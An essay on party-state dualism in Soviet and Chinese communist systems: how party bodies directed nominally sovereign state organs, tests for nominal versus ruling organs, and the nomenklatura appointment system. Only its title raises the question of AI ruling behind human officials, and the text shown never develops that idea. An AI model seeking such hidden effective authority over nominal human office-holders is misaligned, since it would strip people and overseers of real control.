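# Party Rule Behind State Institutions in Communist Systems, and Whether AI Could Rule Behind Human Officials in the Same Way

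## The two hierarchies of the Soviet system

The Soviet Union (1922–1991) had two parallel hierarchies of office. One was the state, made up of elected councils, called soviets, and the ministries that answered to them. The other was the Communist Party, which for nearly all of that time was the only party the authorities allowed. The councils had the legal authority to pass laws and appoint ministers, but in practice party bodies decided what the councils would pass and whom they would appoint. A system like this, in which the state holds formal authority and the party directs it, is called party-state dualism.

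### The state on paper

The *1936 Constitution of the USSR* set out the state hierarchy in its mature form. Under Article 2, the soviets were the "political foundation" of the country, and they rose in tiers from villages and towns up to the Supreme Soviet in Moscow. The Supreme Soviet was the highest organ of state authority and the only one that could legislate. It had two chambers: the Soviet of the Union, with one deputy for every 300,000 people, and the Soviet of Nationalities, with twenty-five deputies from each union republic, whatever its size. Citizens elected both chambers for four years, in practice from a ballot with one name, and a law needed a simple majority in each.

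The Supreme Soviet met only twice a year, and between sessions most of its powers passed to its Presidium, a standing body of forty-two people. The Presidium issued decrees and interpreted the laws. It could annul the government's decisions, ratify treaties, and dismiss and appoint ministers, subject to confirmation at the next session. It also served as a collective head of state, and its chairman received foreign ambassadors.

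The government was the Council of People's Commissars, or Sovnarkom, which became the Council of Ministers in 1946. Both chambers appointed it at a joint sitting, and it answered to them, or to the Presidium when they were not sitting. Ministers had three days to answer a deputy's question. Each union republic (eleven in 1936, fifteen at the end) had its own Supreme Soviet, Presidium and government on the same pattern. The top bodies had different names in the earlier *First Union Constitution* of 1924, which vested supreme power in a Congress of Soviets and, between congresses, in a Central Executive Committee. It also gave every republic the right to leave the union.

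The chapters on the organs of power do not mention the party and, read alone, describe a parliamentary state with an unusually strong parliament. A short clause among the articles on citizens' rights did mention the party.

### The party beside it

The party had its own hierarchy. A congress of delegates elected the Central Committee, which elected two smaller bodies, the Politburo and the Secretariat. The Politburo made the main policy decisions. The Secretariat prepared those decisions, handled appointments and ran the apparatus, the party's full-time paid staff. The general secretary headed the Secretariat and was usually the country's leader. Under the party's rules, as under the state's, lower bodies elected higher ones. In practice, authority ran from the top down, because the leaders drew up the lists of candidates that the lower bodies approved.

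| | State | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Large assembly | Supreme Soviet | Party congress |
| Acts between its meetings | Presidium of the Supreme Soviet | Central Committee |
| Regular decisions | Council of Ministers (Sovnarkom until 1946) | Politburo |
| Permanent staff | Ministries | Secretariat and its apparatus |
| Top office | Chairman of the Council of Ministers (premier); chairman of the Presidium (head of state) | General secretary |
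| In a union republic | The republic's own Supreme Soviet, Presidium and government | The republic's central committee and its first secretary |
| In a province or town | Local soviet and its executive committee | Local party committee and its first secretary |

From 1952 to 1966 the Politburo was called the Presidium of the Central Committee, which can be confused with the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, a different body. From 1953 to 1966 the general secretary was called the first secretary.

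The party and state hierarchies had similar structures, but the state was a federation and the party was not. In March 1919, before the Soviet Union existed, a party congress noted that Ukraine, Latvia, Lithuania and Byelorussia were separate soviet republics, but resolved that this was no reason to turn the party into a federation of independent parties. As a result, republics with a legal right to secede had ruling parties that took orders from Moscow.

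### How the party came to direct the state, 1917 to the mid-1920s

Vladimir Lenin, who led the Bolsheviks, as the Communists then called themselves, had described a very different system in *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote in the late summer of 1917. He expected armed workers to take over the running of production almost at once. He believed the work would be mostly "accounting and control", which capitalism had already made simple enough for anyone who could read and do arithmetic. Everyone would become an employee of "the state of the Soviets of Workers' and Soldiers' Deputies", and the state would begin to wither away as people learned to administer things themselves.

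Lenin hardly mentions the party in *The State and Revolution*. The political theorist Ralph Miliband (1970), in his paper *Lenin's The State and Revolution*, counted three references to it, two of them incidental. In the third, Lenin wrote of a vanguard "capable of assuming power", which Miliband observed can be read as meaning either the working class or the party that leads it. Lenin thus left open which of the two would hold power, the question that mattered most for what came after.

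Within weeks of Lenin writing the book, the Bolsheviks took power by force. In January 1918 they dispersed the elected Constituent Assembly, in which they had won about a quarter of the vote. They clearly meant to rule, but they had not worked out which of their institutions would govern. At first it was a state body, Sovnarkom. Lenin governed as its chairman and never held the post of general secretary. Lara Douds, in *Inside Lenin's Government* (2018), argues from archival records that Sovnarkom was the main executive in these years, and that the Politburo gradually took over its role during the civil war. In her view, the Bolsheviks tried to govern through soviet institutions, but the war and economic collapse defeated the attempt. The Politburo gained this role partly because, as the *Times Higher Education* review of her book (2018) summarises it, ministers often went straight there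 to get a decision faster than Sovnarkom's own bureaucracy could give them one.

The Bolsheviks' first Politburo, formed in October 1917, did not outlast the seizure of power, according to *Iosif Vissarionovich Stalin*, an entry in Archontology's online register of office-holders. For the next year and a half, without one, a handful of people made the decisions. At the Eighth Party Congress in March 1919, V. V. Osinskii, a delegate from the Moscow organisation, complained that the Central Committee did not exist as a collective body and that Lenin and Yakov Sverdlov, perhaps with one other official, too often settled matters between them, according to Löwenhardt, Ozinga and van Ree's *Debating Club*. Sverdlov, who had died just before the congress, had run the party's Secretariat while serving as the formal head of the Soviet state. Osinskii wanted a stronger Central Committee of twenty-one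 members. Grigory Zinoviev, speaking for the leadership, thought the complaint exaggerated and proposed nineteen.

On 23 March the congress adopted a resolution endorsing three smaller bodies: the Politburo, the Secretariat, and an Organisational Bureau (Orgburo) for staffing and internal affairs. The archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History reproduces it as *Centralization of the Communist Party* (1919). The resolution provided for a Secretariat of one responsible secretary and five technical secretaries, who were to organise a series of departments and report to the full Central Committee every two weeks. Early *Party Membership Rules* in the same archive stated that the Central Committee directed the central soviet bodies "by means of party factions". These factions, later called party groups, were the party members inside a state body, who organised to carry out party instructions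 there.

The Secretariat then grew quickly. According to Nathan Sperber's New Left Review essay on party and state in China and the Soviet Union, it built specialist departments to collect data, assign staff, deal with local party committees and run propaganda. By 1921–22 it was taking over appointments in the state as well as in the party, and government officials routinely asked the Politburo to decide administrative questions.

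Lenin complained about this publicly in his report to the Eleventh Party Congress on 27 March 1922, using a story about canned meat. A French businessman had offered to sell some for Soviet money while Moscow was starving. On 11 February the Politburo, at the request of one of its members, Lev Kamenev, passed a resolution pointing out to the trade commissariat that importing food was desirable. At the end of the month the meat was still on a ship in the port of Libau, and the Moscow officials blamed red tape at the commissariat. The purchase went through only after Kamenev spoke in person to Leonid Krasin, the commissar for foreign trade. Two investigations followed. Lenin asked sarcastically how 4,700 responsible officials could possibly buy food abroad without the Politburo's consent.

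Lenin, who was describing the system from inside as it formed, said that everything that came up in Sovnarkom was "dragged before the Political Bureau". Formal rules could hardly stop this, he explained, because the country had one governing party and no one could forbid a party member to take a complaint to its leadership. He said he was "greatly to blame" because Sovnarkom and the Political Bureau had communicated largely through him. When illness kept him from work, the two bodies stopped working in unison and Kamenev had to carry a triple load.

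Lenin still wanted all difficult questions of state to go to the Politburo, but he wanted it relieved of the petty ones. He asked that commissars answer for their own work and attend Sovnarkom in person instead of sending deputies, and that Sovnarkom's prestige be raised. He also wanted one of his deputy chairmen, Alexei Rykov, to sit in the leading bodies of both party and state, so that there would be a "tie-up" between them. The remedy was weak because it depended on restraint by the people who gained from going over Sovnarkom's head, and on a few individuals holding posts on both sides, an arrangement that had just failed when Lenin fell ill.

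On 3 April 1922, Joseph Stalin became general secretary. Lenin's health collapsed soon afterwards, and he died in January 1924. His absence lowered Sovnarkom's standing further. According to Sperber, there was little doubt by the mid-1920s that the Politburo and the Secretariat dominated the political system.

Sperber judges that the Bolsheviks neither anticipated nor intended this model of party-state relations. This seems right about the institutions. The Politburo was a wartime expedient, officials brought it business because it was quick, and the head of the government complained about the result at a congress. But the judgement does not apply to the party's monopoly of power, which was deliberate. Miliband quotes Lenin defending "the dictatorship of one party" in 1919, and saying in 1921 that the party could not help fusing its own authorities with those of the soviets. Miliband also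 rejects the idea that the civil war explains the outcome. He argues that the war made things worse, but that a class needs some organisation to rule on its behalf, and if only one party may do so, that party has to dominate the state. Douds and Sperber give more weight to circumstances. The two views are fairly easy to reconcile. The monopoly made it very likely that some party body would dominate the state, while the war and the daily convenience of officials help explain why it was the Politburo and the Secretariat, and why it happened so fast.

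### The party leaders and their state offices

The party's leader was often neither premier nor head of state, so an outsider could not have attributed his power to either office.

| Party leader | Led the party | Premier while party leader | Head of state while party leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Stalin | April 1922 – March 1953 | From May 1941 | Never |
| Nikita Khrushchev | September 1953 – October 1964 | From March 1958 | Never |
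| Leonid Brezhnev | October 1964 – November 1982 | Never | From June 1977 |
| Mikhail Gorbachev | March 1985 – August 1991 | Never | From October 1988 |

Stalin is the clearest case. He held several government posts during and after the revolution, but he gave up his last commissariat in July 1923 and left the Revolutionary Military Council that August. Archontology lists no state office for him from then until 6 May 1941. He sat in some collective state bodies, including the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet from 1938, but headed none of them. During these years he forced the peasants into collective farms, industrialised the country and carried out the Great Terror. Rykov was premier until December 1930, followed by Vyacheslav Molotov, and Mikhail Kalinin was head of state throughout.

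This period ended when Stalin, who held no post in the government, "dismissed [Molotov] as head of government and assumed the office himself", according to Archontology's *Vyacheslav Molotov*. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet issued the decree that made this legal, but the power to remove Molotov lay with Stalin.

Formal office and real power could also differ within the party. After the congress of 1934, the Central Committee stopped confirming Stalin as general secretary and approved him simply as one of its secretaries, the title he used to sign documents through the late 1930s and 1940s. His power did not visibly change. Meanwhile, 2,000 to 3,000 decisions a year went out in the Politburo's name, according to Rees (2004) in *The Nature of Stalin's Dictatorship*. Rees asks how far the Politburo was still a real centre of decision and how far it had become a façade for Stalin's personal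 rule.

Stalin's death in March 1953 separated the posts again. Georgy Malenkov became premier, and Khrushchev became first secretary in September. It was not yet obvious that the party post was the stronger one, since Stalin had ruled as premier for twelve years. *U.S.S.R* (Janda, 1980) traces what followed. In 1955 Nikolai Bulganin replaced Malenkov and was easier for Khrushchev to work with. In 1957 a majority of the Politburo voted to remove Khrushchev, but he survived by calling the much larger Central Committee, which reversed the decision. Party bodies made both decisions. Khrushchev became premier as well only after this, and in October 1964 the Central Committee removed him from both posts.

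His successors divided them, with Brezhnev leading the party and Alexei Kosygin the government. Brezhnev led the party for more than twelve years before he also became chairman of the Presidium in 1977. Gorbachev took the same office three and a half years after becoming party leader. He then became chairman of a reformed Supreme Soviet in May 1989 and president, a newly created office, in March 1990. He remained president for four months after resigning as general secretary.

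By then about sixteen other states had adopted versions of the Soviet arrangement. The largest, the People's Republic of China, still has a party hierarchy that directs a state hierarchy.

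## How to tell a nominal organ from a ruling one, and why regimes keep both

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, is in law the country's highest organ of state power. It has nearly 3,000 delegates, and according to The China Project's *Xi Jinping is gaining support from Party elites, the numbers say* (2021), it has never voted down a proposal. This record could mean that the congress decides nothing, that delegates agreed with everything they passed, or that leaders withdrew proposals that looked likely to fail. Telling these explanations apart requires a definition of a nominal organ and evidence besides the votes.

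A nominal organ has legal authority over a matter that another body actually decides. Effective authority is the power to settle a matter, whoever signs the act. If the Politburo would have prevailed in a disagreement with the Supreme Soviet, it had effective authority and the Supreme Soviet was nominal. An adviser who usually persuades a minister but cannot overrule the minister has only influence, which is weaker than effective authority.

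An organ can be nominal on one matter and ruling on another. A council of ministers may have no say over foreign policy and still decide how much coal a region gets. The definition depends on what would happen if the two bodies disagreed, but they may never disagree, so observers mostly have to infer the answer from other evidence.

### Four tests

One sign of a nominal organ is that someone else settles the matter before the formal vote. *Chinese Parliament Meets* (Przychodniak, 2023) describes how China's parliament adopts laws that the party has already approved, and the appointments it made in March 2023 followed from decisions at the party congress of October 2022. Prior approval proves little on its own, because legislatures everywhere vote on bills that ministers, civil servants and committees have already worked out, and a legislature that could still reject such a bill is not nominal.

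Another test is who chooses the office-holders. *Nodding or Needling* (Malesky and Schuler, 2010) describes Vietnam's 2007 National Assembly election, in which 876 candidates stood for 493 seats. The central state and party apparatus nominated and vetted 165 of them. Provincial commissions under the Fatherland Front, an umbrella organisation that the party had set up, chose the other 711. Officials placed the most favoured central candidates in districts with weak opponents, and had a list of the assembly's future leaders before anyone voted. Even so, twelve of the central candidates lost. Choosing office-holders also doesn't guarantee control over them afterwards. Some US Supreme Court judges later rule against the president who picked them, because a judge with life tenure needs nothing more from the president.

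The third test is who can remove office-holders in practice. In Molotov's case that was Stalin, although the Presidium signed the decree. This test can also mislead, because a body may be able to dismiss officials without deciding what they do. Voters in a democracy, for example, can remove a government every few years but do not set its policies.

The last test is who wins an open conflict. It comes closest to the definition because the disagreement is real rather than imagined. When the Vietnamese leadership wanted Hanoi to annex the neighbouring province of Ha Tay, many delegates attacked the plan in the assembly, but the leadership won by calling on the delegates who had stayed silent. Such conflicts are rare, largely because the weaker side can see how they would end, and a single result may depend a good deal on luck and timing. Anyone who judged only by Khrushchev's victory in 1957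 would have overrated his hold on power, which he lost seven years later.

Each test can mislead in a different way. Looking at prior decisions or appointments makes many independent bodies look like puppets. Open conflicts are better evidence, but there are very few of them to study. If all four tests point to the same body, the conclusion is fairly safe. If they disagree, removal and conflict should usually count for more, because a body that cannot be overruled or replaced has little reason to defer to anyone.

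### Concepts that resemble party-state dualism

The idea that a constitution has a showy part and a working part predates the Soviet Union. In *The English Constitution*, the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot divided old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which inspire reverence in the population, and "efficient" parts, through which they actually work. He argued that a constitution must first gain authority and then use it. The Queen headed the dignified part and the Prime Minister the efficient part. The Cabinet, a committee of Parliament that met in secret and usually kept no minutes, connected the legislature to the government.

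The Politburo resembled Bagehot's efficient part of government in working secretly behind a dignified part. It differed from his Cabinet, which held power only while the House of Commons supported it, because the Politburo chose the deputies of the Supreme Soviet and they could not dismiss it. Bagehot also assumed that people revere the part that does not rule, whereas the Soviet party wanted much of that reverence for itself.

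Karl Loewenstein, a German political theorist, classified whole constitutions rather than their parts, and compared them to suits of clothes. Costa's *Rethinking constitutional ontology* sets out Loewenstein's three types. A normative constitution governs politics in practice, like a suit that fits and is worn. A nominal constitution is legally valid, but the country is not yet ready to follow it, so it is like a suit that hangs in the closet until the country grows into it. A semantic constitution records who already holds power, for their benefit, and is like a suit worn as a disguise.

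A nominal organ differs from a nominal constitution and can exist under any of Loewenstein's three types of constitution. The 1936 Soviet constitution does not fit his scheme very well. It was not nominal in his sense, because the Soviet leaders were not waiting for the country to grow into parliamentary rule. But a semantic constitution is supposed to show where power lies, and the Soviet constitution's chapters on the organs of power did not. Costa makes the general complaint that Loewenstein has no category for constitutions that have little effect and were never intended to limit anyone's power. The terms are also easy to confuse, because the political scientist Giovanni Sartori used "nominal" for what Loewenstein called semantic, and "façade" for what Loewenstein called nominal.

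Party-state dualism concerns which organisation gives the orders, which may be perfectly lawful, whereas Ernst Fraenkel's "dual state" concerns how a regime treats its own laws. *The Dual State* (Fraenkel, 1941) distinguishes a "normative state" that generally respected the laws of Nazi Germany from a "prerogative state" that violated them. Fraenkel, who practised law in Berlin until 1938, got the idea from a labour case that went twice to the country's highest labour court. A court might strictly enforce a contract one day and abandon the rules the next because the matter had become political, so a single office can treat the law in both ways. Fraenkel counted the Nazi party as one instrument of the prerogative state.

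The historian Robert Paxton's *The Anatomy of Fascism* (2004) describes the parallel structures that fascist parties built, such as party police and party courts, which copied state agencies and then competed with them. The Soviet party's departments also matched the ministries, but they ordinarily directed the ministries' work instead of doing it themselves. Under this arrangement, called party-state dualism, a party secretary tells the police whom to arrest instead of having a party militia make the arrests. Some regimes have had both parallel structures and party-state dualism.

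"Deep state" is a Turkish expression for a hidden network of soldiers, spies and officials that steers or obstructs the elected government. Its members are state employees who escape their superiors' control, whereas the Soviet state was controlled by a separate organisation, the Communist Party, which publicly declared that it was in charge. The claim that a deep state exists is also much harder to check, because its supposed members deny it.

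### Some hard cases

In Britain the monarch appoints the prime minister and must assent to every law. No monarch has refused assent since 1708. In 1834 William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government and appointed Robert Peel, who could not get a majority in the Commons and resigned within months, and Melbourne returned as prime minister. By then the monarch was clearly nominal on legislation, but less clearly so on appointments. Bagehot thought that when Lord Palmerston died, the Queen might well have a real choice between two or three statesmen. So a country can have a nominal head of state and a secretive committee, such as the British cabinet, that rules in its place without having anything like party-state dualism, provided that an assembly which voters choose in contested elections can remove the committee.

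A disciplined parliamentary majority is harder to classify. For decades, Japan's Liberal Democratic Party required cabinet bills to clear party committees before they went to parliament, where its members voted as a bloc. Judged only by who settled bills beforehand, the Japanese parliament would count as nominal, and for many individual bills it arguably was. But the people who settled a bill in the party meeting were largely the same people who held the legal power to pass it, and a group of them could have left the party and voted it down. Voters could also remove them, and in 2009 they gave another party the majority. In the Soviet Union, neither deputies nor voters had another party to turn to.

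The same problem can arise inside the ruling party, as it did in China under Deng Xiaoping. In the 1980s Deng was the country's most powerful leader without being general secretary, premier or president. In 1987 he also left the Central Committee and the Politburo's Standing Committee, the small group that nominally ran the party. According to the University of Maryland's *Excerpts from Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and Zhao Ziyang* (1989), Zhao, the general secretary, told Gorbachev on 16 May 1989 that the new Central Committee had decided after the 1987 congress to turn to Deng "in all big questions". The party had not published the decision.

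Student protesters were then occupying Tiananmen Square, and Zhao's remark became a political event. That July, Gorbachev told the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, that Zhao had made the remark before the journalists left the room, and that he suspected Zhao wanted to pin responsibility for the crisis on Deng (Wilson Center, *Excerpts from the Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and Rajiv Gandhi*, 1989). According to the 8964 Museum, however, Zhao told Deng in an unanswered letter of 28 May that he had meant to protect Deng's image, since Deng was nominally only chairman of the Central Military Commission.

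The crisis also gave an unusually clear result on the conflict test. The five-member Standing Committee deadlocked over whether to impose martial law in Beijing. Documents published by George Washington University show that party elders, led by Deng, settled the question and called in the army. In June the Central Committee voted Zhao out and replaced him with Jiang Zemin. The committee had the formal power to do so, but NZPA-Reuter's *Shanghai party leader gets Zhao's job* reported that the meeting left little doubt that supreme power still lay with Deng.

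On the largest questions, then, the party's own top bodies were nominal, so an observer who had found the party behind the state had still not identified the person who ruled. But Deng's authority was only partly personal. It also rested on an unpublished decision, and the one important office he kept gave him command of the army.

A U.S. court had to decide whether the Chinese party counts as the state after Missouri sued China, the party and seven other Chinese bodies over COVID-19. American law shields foreign states from most lawsuits, and Missouri argued that the party was not a foreign state. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit disagreed in *The State of Missouri v. The Peoples Republic of China* (2024). Missouri's own complaint alleged that the party exercised "direction and control" over all the other defendants, including the government. The court reasoned that a body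 with that role was "in substance" the same body politic that governs China. The party therefore shared the state's immunity, and the only claim that survived was that China had hoarded protective equipment.

The ruling is poor evidence about how China works, because none of the defendants appeared and the judges had to take Missouri's factual allegations as true at that stage. But it does show that a court may look past formal status to effective authority, as a Russian court had done with the Soviet party in 1992. Controlling the state is not quite the same as being the state, and the difference soon mattered when the lower court doubted that Missouri could serve legal papers on the party by email. The State of Missouri's *Memorandum in Response to the Court's April 10, 2024 Memorandum and Order* pointed out that the appeal judges had called the party both a "foreign state" and an "alter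 ego" of one. Dodge's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* reports that the lower court entered a default judgment of more than $24 billion against all nine defendants in March 2025.

### Why regimes keep nominal organs

A party that can rule through its own offices has no obvious reason to pay for a parliament. Malesky and Schuler report a common answer among political scientists, that dictators would not spend heavily on legislatures that were only for show. The spending suggests that legislatures serve a purpose but does not prove it, because regimes can keep institutions out of habit, and the Soviet councils existed before the party came to direct them. There are at least five more specific explanations, which fit different organs.

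The most familiar reason for keeping both is legitimacy. People may obey a law more willingly if an elected assembly has passed it. Vietnam's prime minister, president and party general secretary all ran for the National Assembly in 2007, each won more than 89 percent of the vote in his district, and none took a substantive role there. Malesky and Schuler infer that they ran purely for the democratic credentials. That is a reasonable inference, but it does not show that any voter was impressed. These regimes also do not try very hard to make it look as if the assembly rules. Zhao Leji (2026), in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, began his review of the year for China's congress with the leadership of the party's Central Committee "with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core". If the congress makes party rule more acceptable, it probably does so as a ceremony of national approval, since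 its own chairman does not present it as the place where decisions are made.

A more practical reason to keep both is division of labour. A small group of party leaders cannot draft every law or run every railway, as Lenin found when the purchase of canned meat came before the Politburo. Vietnam's leadership has built up the assembly's capacity to write laws. A rule adopted in 2002 required at least a quarter of the delegates to serve full time, because the few full-time members could not research and draft enough legislation. Assembly committees began to amend bills vigorously, though they did not reject them.

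This explains ministries and expert committees well, but it does much less to explain a huge assembly of part-time delegates that meets once a year, like China's. The Chinese congress did some real legislative work during the reform era, when its committees initiated laws and held hearings. CSIS's *The Completed Construction of the Xi Jinping System of Governance* concludes that this work has largely ended, yet the party has kept the congress.

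Nominal organs can also take the blame. Vietnamese delegates question ministers on live television, and during the economic crisis of March 2008 they put 87 questions to the finance minister, 58 percent of them critical. Some analysts have linked the dismissals of an education minister and an environment minister to poor performances in these sessions. Dismissing a minister may shield the party leaders who set the policy from blame. But this works only while the public thinks the minister was responsible, which is harder to believe when the party proclaims its own leadership. Students in Beijing began putting up placards the day after Zhao told Gorbachev who made the big decisions, according to Radio Free Asia's *Behind the Scenes of China's 1989 Student Movement*.

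The explanation with the most detailed evidence is that an assembly can give the party a controlled way to learn what people are unhappy about, which is hard to find out when it punishes criticism. Malesky and Schuler tested a related theory, that these assemblies let groups outside the ruling circle press their interests safely. They collected more than 800 pages of transcripts from four question sessions of the assembly elected in 2007. They coded each of the 776 questions by whether it criticised a minister or the government, raised a local issue, or mentioned voters, then compared the results with the delegates' careers and elections.

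Only 162 of the 493 delegates asked anything. The Vietnamese have a name for the rest, "nodding delegates". But 31 percent of the questions were critical, 17 percent dealt with local issues and 20 percent mentioned voters. Who spoke up depended heavily on how a delegate had got there. After allowing for age, career, province and so on, the model gave these predictions:

| Type of delegate | Questions asked | Share of questions critical |
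|---|---|---|
| Local nominee, full time | 2.5 | 26% |
| Local nominee, part time | 0.8 | 10% |
| Central nominee, full time | 0.9 | 9% |
| Central nominee, part time | 0.9 | 10% |

The percentages count silent delegates as asking no critical questions. When Malesky and Schuler dropped the silent delegates, the estimates for full-time status and nomination stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. The evidence on how much delegates speak is therefore stronger than the evidence on how harshly they speak. Delegates from closely fought districts were also more critical, although this pattern did not appear when four journalists rated the questions for severity. These delegates may have criticised often but avoided the most dangerous criticisms.

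A nominal organ can thus carry real complaints upward without being a ruling one. By the time of the study, the assembly had defeated a party nominee for a ministerial or leadership post only twice in its history, and the vote on Ha Tay shows what happened when a party decision met resistance.

Two later experiments help show the limits of the information argument. *Testing legislator responsiveness to citizens and firms in single-party regimes* (Todd, Malesky and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen Vietnamese delegates information about citizens' opinions before a 2018 session. These delegates prepared more for debates and were more likely to speak, though the evidence on what they said was mixed. *Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, 2014) reports a less encouraging trial, in which researchers publicised the performance of randomly chosen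 delegates. This had no effect on average, but the delegates who got the most exposure took part less and did worse when seeking re-election. Delegates who depend on the party for their careers seem to be franker when fewer people are watching. An assembly that is good for gathering information may therefore be worse as a public display, and vice versa.

A seat in a powerless assembly can still benefit its holder, which gives the party something to hand out. Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament*, found that more than 500 deputies to China's congress were chief executives of companies. He compared companies whose executives held seats in the congress of 2008 to 2012 with other Chinese companies, weighted to match them on relevant financial characteristics before that congress began. He estimated that a seat added about 1.5 percentage points to a company's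 yearly returns and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin.

Most of the benefit seemed to come from reputation rather than formal influence over policy. Matching cannot rule out that the party picked executives whose companies were about to do well for reasons the accounts did not show. Still, the finding fits a body whose members have prestige but little power, since banks and customers may well treat a seat as a sign of good connections. This explanation is harder to apply to Vietnam, where delegates earn little and have hardly any say over budgets, though some entrepreneurs seem to have sought seats to meet the people who did have a say.

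Regimes also keep nominal organs for foreign recognition, because governments sign treaties with states and international organisations give seats to states. In February 1944 the Supreme Soviet amended the constitution to let the union republics conduct their own foreign relations. Later that year, in negotiations over the future United Nations, the Soviet delegation asked for membership for all sixteen republics. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to support seats for two, Ukraine and Byelorussia. Both became founding members with their own delegations and voted as Moscow wished.

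Roosevelt and Churchill knew that Moscow directed both republics, and they agreed to the two seats as part of a larger bargain. Britain was in a weak position to object on principle, since India was also to be a founding member while still under British rule. The republics' constitutions gave an agreement reached on other grounds a legal form that everyone could accept. This was a real gain, but it came more than twenty years after the Soviet Union had set up its republics, and fourteen of the sixteen got no seat. The gain could be a reason for keeping such institutions, but it was hardly the reason for creating them.

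## Control of appointments

In the Soviet Union, the party chose and removed officials through the nomenklatura, lists of posts that no one could fill or vacate without the approval of a particular party body. The word later also came to mean the people in those posts.

The practice began as an improvisation during the civil war and continued after the emergency ended. During the war the party had too few reliable people, so its central staff sent them wherever the need was worst. Lewin (2003), in *Rebuilding the Soviet nomenklatura 1945-1948*, reports that under party rules local members elected their own secretary, but when a town badly needed one, Moscow sent somebody and the members promptly elected him.

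The Central Committee's personnel department assigned 10,351 officials to posts in 1922 and another 12,227 between May and December 1923. Stalin told the party congress of April 1923 that the party needed people who understood directives and could "accept them as their very own", and that the department had to study each nominee in detail. The same congress instructed the Central Committee to select leading officials for the soviets and the economy as well as for the party.

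Placing thousands of people one at a time was chaotic, and party members compared the department's corridors to a labour exchange. From 1925 the centre worked from approved lists, which it did not publish. By mid-1926 the lists covered 1,535 posts, of which 641 were top jobs in party and state agencies. The other 894 were "elective" positions, mostly seats on the leading bodies of the state, including Sovnarkom.

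### How a listed post was filled

Party staff first put a post on a list and assigned it to a party body of suitable rank. The CIA's *Summary of Nomenklatura* (1984), a digest of a book by the Soviet defector Michael Voslensky, gives examples from the later Soviet period. The Politburo handled the appointments of ministers and ambassadors, and the Secretariat handled those of deputy ministers and institute directors. Republics, provinces and towns had their own lists.

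When a post fell vacant, Lewin thinks the agency with the vacancy probably proposed a candidate in most cases, though the party's staff could also suggest names and was supposed to keep a reserve of them. The personnel department then went through the candidate's file, which included regular assessments by his superiors, and the assigned body approved or refused him. The formal employer acted only after that, through a ministry's order, for example, or a decree of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet.

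Many posts needed more than one approval. In 1947 the Moscow city party committee had 4,309 posts on its list. Its bureau made the final decision on 2,727 of them, its personnel department negotiated 708 with other bodies, and 874 went to the Central Committee.

The party also controlled dismissals. *Nomenklatura* (Harasymiw, 1969) quotes a 1962 Soviet party handbook warning Communist directors that they could not release anyone from a listed post without the party body's decision. A director therefore had limited control over a deputy in such a post, and the deputy knew that the party body decided whether he could be dismissed.

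Holders of listed posts did not have to be party members, but the party insisted on the right to approve them. In 1946, about 3.5 per cent of those on the central list were not members.

### Elected offices

The party approved candidates for elected offices before the vote. The responsible committee chose a candidate, the party group in the soviet or trade union nominated him, and the members voted for him, usually unanimously. The party also planned the make-up of whole assemblies. Harasymiw notes that it told local organisations what proportions of workers, women and party members to nominate. The composition of each new soviet, which commissions reported on, could therefore be known before election day.

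Voters could in principle reject a candidate, and members of the party's own branches occasionally did. According to a 1969 party journal that Harasymiw cites, members had rejected 534 candidates for branch secretary. There were 350,000 branches, so this was about one rejection for every 650 branches.

Some officials skipped the vote entirely. In Kazakhstan in 1956, a city party secretary and a soviet official removed the chairman of the city soviet and installed a comrade "who had been elected by no one". In Karaganda, a party bureau replaced a district chairman without going to the soviet. A Soviet writer condemned both cases as gross violations of Soviet democracy. The offence was skipping the vote, since deciding its result beforehand was normal.

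### The Chinese lists

China had set up a system on Soviet lines by 1955. Its workings are unusually well documented because the personnel bureau of the People's Bank of China printed a collection of the rules in 1985. In *China's Nomenklatura System* (1987), John P. Burns used this collection to reconstruct how the bank would appoint a deputy bureau head.

To appoint a deputy bureau head, the head of the bureau picks someone from a reserve list and sends the name to the bank's headquarters and to its party core group, a handful of senior party members inside the bank. The core group reviews and approves the candidate, then tells the bank's personnel office. The personnel office tells headquarters, which makes the appointment. The core group then reports the change to the Organization Department, the part of the Central Committee's staff that manages personnel. An outsider who saw only the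 letter of appointment would think the bank's management had chosen the deputy.

The central list of 1984 included the premier, ministers and provincial governors, as well as the heads of the Daqing oil field and the museum in the old imperial palace. Lower-level lists also covered posts outside the government. For example, the leaders of the national Buddhist, Islamic, Taoist, Protestant and Catholic associations were on the list of a party core group in the government's religious affairs bureau.

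People's congresses formally elected many of these officials, so a 1980 rule required the organisers to send the nominees' names to the relevant party committee before the election. Provincial committees did not always comply. In 1982 the central authorities complained that they sometimes wanted to change a congress's choice of official, but once the decision was public it was "not convenient to make a change". Even a nominal organ's vote therefore constrained the party somewhat. The party could presumably have overturned the vote, but only by showing everyone that the congress's decision did not count.

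The centre also had too many officials to keep track of. In 1983 the Central Committee managed about 13,000 directly, and it sometimes mistakenly overruled local recommendations because it did not know local needs. In August 1984 it handed roughly two-thirds of these posts to provincial committees and to core groups in the ministries. Each party committee would now control appointments one level below itself instead of two. Tens of thousands of other posts went on a second list. Lower bodies filled these posts themselves and reported on them every six months.

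| | Posts the centre controlled | Posts on all party lists |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, mid-1926 | 1,535 | unknown |
| Soviet Union, late 1946 | 41,883 | more than 1 million |
| Soviet Union, early 1980s | about 51,000 | 1.5 to 2 million |
| China, 1983 | about 13,000 | about 8 million |
| China, after August 1984 | about 5,000 | about 8 million |

Only the figures for 1926 and 1946 come from archival records of the lists, and several of the others are little better than informed guesses. The Chinese total is the number of "responsible people" in the 1982 census. Hough, Hirai and Kimura (1984), in *Evolution in the Soviet Political System*, inferred a Soviet total of more than 1.5 million from the 15,600 posts on the lists of town and district committees in one province, Novosibirsk. Voslensky's estimate of 750,000 people in the ruling class covers a narrower group.

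The lists covered between 1.5 and 2 per cent of the labour force in both the Soviet Union and China, but the two countries differed greatly in how many appointments the centre kept for itself. Part of the difference arises because the Soviet central list included senior army posts, which China kept on a separate list. Even allowing for this, Moscow reserved several times as many appointments as Beijing did, for a much smaller population.

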